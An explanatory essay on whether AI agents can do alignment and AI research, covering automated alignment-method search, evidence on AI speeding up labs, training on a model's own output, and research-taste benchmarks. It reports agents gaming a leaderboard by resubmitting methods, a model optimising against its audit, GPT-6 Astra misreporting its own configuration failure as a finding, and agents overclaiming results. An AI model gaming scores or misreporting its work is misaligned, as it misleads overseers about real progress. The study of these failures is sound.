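People give AlphaEvolve its problem and starting program. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, which Anthropic published in August 2026, Chen, Wen and Kirchner gave agents more to decide. They tested whether agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 could invent training methods that make small open models behave better. The ten failures they studied included flattering users, stating known falsehoods under pressure, making unsupported claims and hiding uncertainty.

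For each failure, four agents first surveyed the literature. Five more then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each read the survey and a shared leaderboard, chose a method, and wrote a short paper describing it before seeing any results. After a monitor checked the code, the agent could train the target model for about 30 minutes on one chip, and a separate evaluator scored it.

The evaluator used three to five benchmarks for each failure and measured how much of the possible improvement a method achieved:

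(score − original score) / (perfect score − original score)

If a model starts at 0.6 and training raises it to 0.8, the method has closed half the gap to 1.0. The overall result is the geometric mean of these fractions across the benchmarks, so a method that closes 60% of the gap on two benchmarks and none on a third gets zero. The evaluator also rejected any method that clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

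The agents' best methods reduced all ten failures. The gains carried over to a benchmark that the agents never saw, and to models up to 4.7 times larger. In open-ended conversations with an AI auditor, the retrained models behaved better in almost every comparison. However, their scores on following instructions fell in all ten cases, by about 10 to 12 points in half of them, and the check on general abilities was too coarse to detect this.

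For comparison, 28 people with experience in AI safety research spent up to eight hours each proposing a total of 30 methods for seven of the failures. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. Anthropic says that for deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap and the people closed 20%.

The comparison favored the agents, as the researchers acknowledge. Each person got one attempt and never saw a score, while the agents' result was the best of about 150 attempts. The scoring rule put people at a further disadvantage, because a first try that misses a single benchmark scores zero. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both passed the check on general abilities and scored above zero. The comparison shows that an agent with many tries beats a person with one. That is still useful to know, because an agent costs about $4 an hour and a researcher about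 $150.

The experiment most relevant to generativity compared thirty further runs that each started from one of the human ideas with thirty in which the agents picked their own starting point. The two groups did about equally well, so for these problems the agents did not need a person to suggest the direction.

On their own, the agents mostly stuck to familiar methods. Of the methods for flattery, 98% had the model learn from its own better answers, following one well-known paper. Of those for power seeking, 95% relied on the same general technique. When Chen and colleagues accepted only methods that a language model rated as novel, the winning method's novelty score rose from 39 to 64 for flattery and from 42 to 66 for power seeking, compared with 36 and 41 for the human ideas. The novel methods did as well or better on the benchmarks. In the auditor's conversations, the one for power seeking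 did much better and the one for flattery did worse. The agents could evidently go beyond their usual methods, but did so only when rewarded for it.

They also cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, usually by resubmitting the same method to try for a higher score by chance. This is mild compared with the EURISKO heuristic that put its name on other heuristics' discoveries, but in both cases it was easier to raise the score than to improve what the score was meant to measure.

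People still chose the ten failures and the benchmarks, which is most of what "research direction" usually means. The agents chose methods within those limits. Chen and colleagues say their results may not extend to research without such benchmarks. Models have done much worse on TASTE, a test in which they judge proposals that nobody has yet scored.

Their last experiment was closer to the work of an AI company. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours writing training examples for an early, mostly unaligned version of the slightly stronger Claude Opus 4.8. Its best set had only about 2,400 examples and brought the model to 65% on the audit, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. Sonnet 5 had optimised for that audit, so the true gap may be larger.

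### Is AI speeding up AI research?

These results suggest that AI research as a whole should be going faster. Between October and December 2026, people with access to the companies' data gave four answers about whether it is, and the answers at first seem to conflict.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), a safety report from October, finds no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research. Some parts of the work are becoming automated, but people remain involved. Google's internal index of model capabilities had kept rising at a steady rate, and the company attributed Argon's above-trend score to more computing power and organisational investment.

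At the end of November, Google DeepMind's own chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, seemed to contradict this by calling recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities (The News International, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, 2026). The phrase usually suggests an AI that repeatedly redesigns itself without help, but here it meant AI systems that help scientists design, train and debug the next models. *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* (Faisal, 2026) points out that Kavukcuoglu stopped short of saying that the self-improvement loop runs on its own.

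Both statements can be true because AI can contribute a lot to the work without making it much faster. AI writes over 75% of the lab's production code, yet about 88% of code changes still need repeated human guidance or contributions. Suppose coding takes 30% of a project's time, and the rest is spent planning, waiting for experiments and interpreting them. If AI makes the coding ten times faster, the project still takes 73% as long as before. For the same reason, a 23% faster kernel produced a saving of only 1%.

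Progress may also be getting harder. If each new model takes more work than the last, keeping a steady trend requires more and more effort, and AI may be supplying the increase. Kavukcuoglu would then be right that the lab depends on AI, and Google's index would still show a steady trend. The dates also differ, and Google released three more Gemini 4 models between Argon and the interview.

### Seven times faster

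The most striking evidence for a speed-up comes from a measure of prediction called log-perplexity, or pretraining loss. On 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published this measure for the company's models since GPT-3.5. As Raschka (2026) explains in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, the loss is the average negative natural logarithm of the probability that a model gives to each correct next token in a text it has not seen. A lower loss means better prediction. If a model gives the right tokens probabilities of 0.9 and 0.4, its loss on them is (0.11 + 0.92)/2, or about 0.51.

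The loss is also a description length, because a good predictor makes it possible to store a text in fewer symbols. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) describes modern AI as mostly "*harnessing* the intelligence" that comes from training a compressor on a very large dataset.

Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, analysed the figures for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year from February, 7.1 times as fast. A model that typically gives the right token a probability of 0.60 would reach 0.61 after a year at the old rate and 0.70 at the new one.

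The factor of seven reflects slow progress in the earlier period as much as fast progress in the later one. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, observes that the loss hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. In that time OpenAI made its progress through reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that rewards a model for good answers. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) suggests that the loss then dropped suddenly because OpenAI, after failing to scale up the first stage of training for two years, fixed the problem, applied two years of ordinary human research all at once, and had spare computing power to use. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, has described the first model of the new series in similar terms.

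That account doesn't depend on any contribution from AI researchers, and nothing published so far rules it out, but it doesn't show that AI contributed little. There is also a small chance that the bend is an artefact, because OpenAI measured the loss on a limited amount of its own code and the way its models divide text into tokens changed along the way.

Loss is only part of what makes a model capable. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. The opposite happened in 2026, when the trend in loss changed sharply but the trend in general capability indices did not. METR hypothesized in early December that this happened because models differ in how much they gain from writing longer answers, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet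 och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

Progress on the indices did speed up earlier, and here too AI-run research is only one possible cause. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, finds an acceleration in three of its four measures and dates it to the arrival of reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought and are trained more heavily with reinforcement learning. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread of posts that began in 2024, adds that OpenAI's models roughly doubled their rate of improvement in 2024 and Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. Both jumps may have come from the companies adopting large-scale reinforcement learning, a year apart. Many people credit the second jump to coding agents, but agents were too weak in 2024 to explain the first.

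Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's loss curve on 4 December. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) writes that algorithmic progress has accounted for most of the growth in capabilities in recent years. Anthropic trained most of its 2026 models with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, including some that advanced the frontier.

Algorithmic progress means getting more capability out of the same computation, whoever finds the improvement. Kaplan's account is therefore consistent with people having found nearly all of the improvements, or with Claude having found a good deal of them. Kaplan also calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, which helps to explain Google's finding. Agents can propose a thousand experiments in a day, but the experiments have to share the same chips. The August study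 avoided this limit because each trial took 30 minutes on one chip, but improvements that show up only in very large models can't be tested that way.

The four statements concern different companies and different quantities, and none separates AI's contribution from other factors. A company could measure that contribution by withholding AI tools from some randomly chosen projects for a few months, but the current competition gives companies little reason to try.

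### Can a model learn from its own output?

Most gains in this stage of training came from better data, but the internet supplies only so much text. AI companies already train on text written by models, but Patel and Han did not test whether this really extends the supply. If it doesn't, they say, the main source of progress will stall, though they have no particular reason to expect that.

There is a simple argument that a model can't improve by training on its own output. That output depends only on the model's weights, its prompt and chance, so it can't add information about which of the model's guesses are true. Training on it can also make the model lose rare material. If something appears in one output in a thousand, there is a 37% chance that a thousand outputs will not contain it, and a model trained only on those might never produce it again. Researchers call this gradual loss model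 collapse.

Yet in the August study, 74% of the agents' methods trained a model partly on its own output, and the methods worked. The rules forbade learning from any stronger model. Correcting flattery shows how this is possible. A model may answer a plain question correctly but give a wrong answer when the user insists on it. An agent can collect the model's answers to the plain questions and train it to give the same ones under pressure. The model learns no new facts, but it becomes able to use knowledge it already had when a user pushes back. Raschka similarly describes training in general as a first stage that gives a model its knowledge and later stages that let it reach that knowledge.

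A verifier can do more than that, because it supplies information that was not in the weights. Suppose a model answers a hard question correctly 10% of the time, and each round of training makes it reproduce the answers the verifier accepts, in the same proportions. The table shows how often the model would be right after each round. Both flawed verifiers accept every correct answer and 20% of the wrong ones. One makes its mistakes at random, and the other always accepts the same wrong answers.

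| Rounds of training | No verifier | Exact verifier | Random errors | Consistent errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 1 | 10% | 100% | 36% | 36% |
| 2 | 10% | 100% | 74% | 36% |
| 3 | 10% | 100% | 93% | 36% |

The effects of a verifier's random errors disappear after a few rounds of training, but those of its consistent errors remain. Consistent errors lead the model to give, 64% of the time, wrong answers that the verifier rewards, and further training makes it more confident in them. A language model that grades another often makes consistent errors, such as scoring answers higher for a confident tone, so it provides much weaker training feedback than Lean or a set of software tests.

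AlphaZero goes well beyond what Raschka describes. It learned chess only from games against itself, with only the rules to determine who won, and this was enough for it to form some ideas that qualify as concepts. A model can therefore form concepts from its own output as a by-product of training it to satisfy an exact verifier.

A model trained against a verifier learns only about what the verifier checks. A model trained against Lean could become extremely good at proving theorems, but it would never learn from Lean that Mercury's orbit departs from Newton's theory, which astronomers discovered through telescope observations.

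## Can a machine judge which new ideas are worth keeping?

Lean can't distinguish good definitions from bad ones. David Bessis had to wait nine years for the proof that made his Definition 9.3 famous. A system that wrote a hundred definitions a day and had to wait as long to find out whether each was good would write about 330,000 before it got any feedback on the first.

A machine can't keep every new idea, because each added name makes later searches longer. It has to drop most of them early, on a guess, and it gets no feedback when it drops a good one, because that idea never gets used. It can only discover the opposite mistake, when an idea it kept eventually proves useless. This is the practical side of the verifier gap, the difficulty of judging a concept whose value shows only after later use.

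An idea can take a very long time to prove useful. Apollonius wrote his treatise on ellipses and related curves some 1,800 years before Kepler used ellipses to describe planetary orbits. Cao and Yang propose a general objective for systems that face this delay, in which each step reduces the mismatch between what the system can represent and some target. But the target and the measure of mismatch may both change along the way, and the two researchers call their formula "schematic rather than algorithmic". Others have tried to define a measure of interest that a computer can calculate.

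### A reward for compression progress

AM ranked its concepts by interestingness, using rules and scores that Lenat wrote. Jürgen Schmidhuber wanted a single principle instead. In *Driven by Compression Progress* (2008), he proposed that data are interesting to a system to the extent that the system is getting better at compressing them.

The system keeps a record h of everything it has observed and a program p that reproduces the record. C(p, h) is the number of bits this takes. When the system replaces p with a better program p′, its reward is

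r = C(p, h) − C(p′, h)

Both terms refer to the same record, so collecting more data earns nothing by itself.

Suppose the record holds the distances and periods of the six planets that Kepler knew, at 10 bits per number. A plain list takes 120 bits. A program that contains Kepler's third law needs only the six distances, which take 60 bits, plus perhaps 20 bits for the law. Finding the law therefore earns 40 bits. When Uranus turns up and obeys the law, the reward is zero, because the program hasn't improved. Random static on a television screen earns nothing either, since no program can shorten it. (A system that earned rewards for surprise alone would watch static for ever.)

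People still choose what the system observes, what language its programs are written in and how much computing it can use, and each choice affects the reward. The formula also doesn't measure importance. Working out how a city numbers its buses might save more bits than working out the orbits of six planets.

Schmidhuber's system is rewarded at the moment of compression, so a concept like Kepler's *vis motrix*, which did not shorten his own records, would have brought no reward when he coined it. The system chooses its actions by the total future reward it expects, so in principle it could keep such a concept if it expected a reward later. But it would then have to predict that reward, which was the original problem.

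### Novel and learnable

Edward Hughes and colleagues at Google DeepMind took a different approach in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (2024). They consider a system that produces an endless series of items, such as designs or proofs, and an observer who studies them and tries to predict the later ones. Write ℓ(t, T) for the observer's expected error on item T after studying the first t items. The system is open-ended for that observer if it meets two conditions:

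- Novelty: for any fixed t, and any later item, there is an item later still on which the error is greater.
- Learnability: for any fixed T, the error falls as t increases.

In a table of made-up error values, novelty means the numbers rise from left to right, and learnability means they fall from top to bottom.

| Observer has studied | Error on item 20 | Error on item 30 | Error on item 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
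| The first 5 items | 4 | 6 | 9 |
| The first 10 items | 3 | 5 | 8 |
| The first 15 items | 1 | 4 | 6 |

Schut and colleagues took chess ideas from AlphaZero and kept only those that a weaker network could learn and that human games did not seem to contain.

Human standards enter this definition through the observer. Hughes and colleagues note that a series of aircraft designs might be open-ended for an engineering student but not for a mouse, which can't learn from them. The observer also decides which errors matter, such as errors about whether the plane flies but not about its colour. Even with a sensible observer, the definition applies only to the whole series, so it can't be used to judge a single item, such as the 30th. A series of increasingly elaborate knitting patterns could probably satisfy both of its conditions.

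### Learning what is interesting

Some recent systems learn a measure of interest from mathematics itself. STP, by Kefan Dong and Tengyu Ma (2025), uses a language model both to propose theorems and to prove them. It trains the proposer on those of its own conjectures that the prover could only just prove, so the conjectures get harder as the prover improves. This resembles compression progress, since it favours what the system is close to being able to do. But difficulty is a poor measure of interest. Proving that a particular 200-digit number is prime can be hard, for example, but hardly anyone would be interested in the result.

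George Tsoukalas, Swarat Chaudhuri and colleagues came closer to AM in *Learning Interestingness in Automated Mathematical Theory Formation* (2025). They built FERMAT, an environment in which a program can define concepts, make conjectures and prove theorems. A language model writes short functions that score how interesting each object is. An evolutionary search, much like FunSearch, keeps the functions that guide exploration best and stores useful fragments of them for reuse. The evolved functions beat hand-written ones at rediscovering elementary number theory and finite fields.

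"Best" here means reaching concepts that mathematicians already use, so people supply the standard. A measure learned this way may well work in unfamiliar mathematics too, but testing that would mean waiting to see whether mathematicians adopt the concepts it ranks highly.

Outside mathematics, a paper's citation count is a common proxy for how interesting it is. *TastyBench* (2025) tested whether language models could predict which papers would gather citations fastest. The models did badly, but *TastyBench* suggests that citation speed may be a flawed measure. *Bias Against Novelty in Science* (Wang, Veugelers and Stephan, 2017) supports this concern. It found that highly novel papers are slower than others to attract citations but more likely to be among the most cited in the long run. A machine judge trained on early citations would therefore learn to undervalue the more original papers.

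### Ninety-two pairs of proposals

Another option is to use experts' opinions as the standard. Researchers use "research taste" for the ability to tell in advance which questions and ideas are worth pursuing, and in August 2026 Baig, Joren and Benton, in *TASTE*, tested whether AI models share the taste of people who work on AI safety. They built the test in four steps:

1. Claude Opus 4.6 read 93 proposals that people had written for a research fellowship and worked out questions that might have prompted them. It then wrote 135 new proposals in answer to 45 such questions.
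2. Ten researchers, with between six months and four years of experience, scored the proposals from 1 to 5. Four of them read each one.
3. They discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.
4. Baig and colleagues kept pairs of proposals that one researcher had scored at least two points apart with strong confidence. That researcher's preference became the correct answer.

They then checked how often other researchers, who had not taken part in the same discussion, agreed.

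| Judgments | Agreement with other researchers |
|---|---|
| All, before discussion | 53% |
| All, after discussion | 49% |
| Strong confidence, before discussion | 59% |
| Strong confidence, after discussion | 68% |
| Final 92 pairs | 77% |

The result in the first row is barely better than chance, and discussion helped only where the researchers were already confident. The 77% that people score on the final test therefore covers only cases that someone found clear-cut.

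Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored highest of the AI models, at 60%, and the lowest scored 41%. Random guessing on 92 pairs would score between about 40% and 60% nineteen times out of twenty, so even Fable 5 is only just distinguishable from chance. Baig and colleagues could not distinguish any of the other models from chance, including Claude Opus 5 and Moonshot's Kimi K3.

Some of the models' failures are evident without relying on the experts' judgments. When Baig and colleagues swapped the order of two proposals, the models' stated probabilities moved by up to 25 percentage points, though order should not affect a judgment of quality. The models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered its question, despite instructions not to. Hiding the question raised their scores by 17 percentage points on pairs that shared a question, but there were only 18 such pairs, so the gain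 amounts to about three more correct answers.

A reader of the forum post about *TASTE* objected, fairly, that both people and models had too little to go on. The researchers spent about ten minutes on each proposal, including discussion, and Fable 5 seems to have had no web search. More thought does help at least one model, since Fable 5 scored only 48% when it did little reasoning before answering.

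### What a score of 77% implies

Suppose that one proposal in each pair really is better, and that each researcher picks it with probability p, independently of the others. Two researchers then agree with probability

p² + (1 − p)²

because they can both be right or both be wrong. Agreement of 77% gives a p of about 0.87. A perfect judge would thus agree with the answer key only 87% of the time, and Fable 5's 60% would mean that it picks the better proposal in about 64% of pairs. Before the discussion and filtering, when agreement was 53%, the same formula makes an individual expert right only 62% of the time.

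The assumption of independence is generous. If the experts share a mistaken belief, they will agree for the wrong reason, and a model that avoids the mistake will score lower. Baig and colleagues studied transcripts of the discussions to find the sources of disagreement. In 17% of cases somebody had misread the proposal, which is noise that a careful machine could avoid. In 23% the researchers had different expectations about facts, such as how well a technique would carry over to new cases, and an experiment could eventually settle those. In another 21% they weighed importance, novelty and practicality differently, which no experiment would resolve.

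### Taste when the score comes quickly

Models seem to do much better when experiments return results within hours. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) gave AI models and 24 human experts eight problems from AI research, including how to choose training data. Participants only designed experiments and interpreted the results, while the same AI coder wrote and ran the code for everyone. Each run had 40 hours on a single Nvidia H100 chip.

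The main measure is a multiplier, the chip time the expert needs to reach a given score divided by the chip time the model needs. If the expert takes 40 hours and the model 20, the multiplier is 2. Claude Opus 5.5 achieved 2.3, with a 95% interval from 1.15 to 4.37, at about a thirtieth of the cost. The comparison put the model at a disadvantage in one respect, since it compared the model's average over several runs with the best human attempt at each problem.

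The multiplier of the leading models has doubled every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that. Their final scores relative to the experts doubled about every 14.6 months over the whole period, with no similar acceleration. So the recent change is mostly that models reach a good result with fewer experiments.

Jaffe and Sherburn chose the problems themselves and made them quick to verify, so *TasteVal* measures taste in experiments but not taste in questions. A model can be better at one than the other. In *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026), the newest models designed better studies than those a leading political scientist had published, but mostly failed to pick better questions.

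Quick scoring doesn't guarantee a good idea either. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which agents had to find a new training technique that worked as well as one from a recent paper they had never seen. Their best efforts achieved 15% of that technique's gains, after thousands of dollars' worth of chip time. Owen and Bye's answer to the question in their title is "Not yet, but it will claim otherwise". The target was demanding because it was a method that had already succeeded, and most human attempts to invent a training technique would fall short of it too.

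### Epoch's own work

In October 2026, Epoch AI tested six models on 11 tasks of the kind its own staff do, for which nobody provides a score. The tasks included designing research projects and writing short reports, and the models had one attempt at each with no human help. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that the models were weakest at work that required judgment, such as designing informative experiments and interpreting the results.

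In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) describe a pilot experiment that GPT-6 Astra ran on other AI models. Astra set their output limit too low, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about what the models could do. In *TasteVal*, the same mistake would have led to a bad score, and the model could have corrected it in the next experiment.

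Epoch repeated the exercise with newer models in November. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of them, including the two that top Epoch's index of AI capabilities, met the standard for employees on any task. In October the leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, had met about 65% of the criteria Epoch would use to judge an employee's work. In the research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble identifying the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better human work.

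The last of these failures matters most for generativity. A system that overrates its own work is a verifier with a consistent error, which training would only strengthen. It would also pass over better concepts from others. Epoch's graders have a house style, and one group's tasks are a small sample. But differences in taste could more easily explain an unusual choice of research questions than a preference for the worse of two reports.

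Agents can still be good critics of work they can run, although running code only shows whether a result is correct, not whether anyone needed it. *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026) describes an experiment in which hundreds of agents from 35 laboratories wrote 936 studies over twelve weeks and reviewed one another's work. They reliably found mistakes when they ran the code, but produced few new ideas. In the first laboratory, 20 of the 62 agents publicly corrected claims of their own before publication.

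### Experts who were wrong

If a model did reach 77% on *TASTE*, it could replace a typical reviewer. It isn't clear that this would make it a good judge of new concepts, because typical reviewers are bad at recognising exceptional work. Siler, Lee and Bero (2015) followed 1,008 manuscripts submitted to three leading medical journals, 808 of which were eventually published somewhere. The editors' and reviewers' opinions generally predicted citations, but the journals rejected the 14 manuscripts that later collected the most, 12 of them without sending them to reviewers. A new concept that turned out to matter would belong in this most-cited group.

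A more direct test would be to carry out the proposals and compare the results. *TASTE* is based on fellowship projects that take one or two people four months. At that rate, carrying out its 50 proposals would take 17 to 33 person-years, and would still show only what each idea achieved in four months.

Disagreement among experts also has benefits that agreement scores don't measure. Suppose ten funders each have a 20% chance of backing an odd idea. The chance that at least one of them backs it is 89% if they judge independently, but 20% if they all follow one AI model with the same 20% chance of backing it. Science has given dropped ideas second chances, and a single machine judge could remove those chances even if it were as accurate as each person it replaced. Using several models might not help much if they learned from the same text.

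Researchers could test a model's judgment against later use without waiting by training it only on text from 1930 or earlier. They would show it pairs of ideas published in the 1920s and check whether it picks the ones that lasted. The historical models available in 2026 are probably too weak for this, and modern models have already been trained on text that shows which ideas lasted. Even with a strong enough historical model, the test would partly measure agreement with human choices, since some ideas last because influential people took them up.
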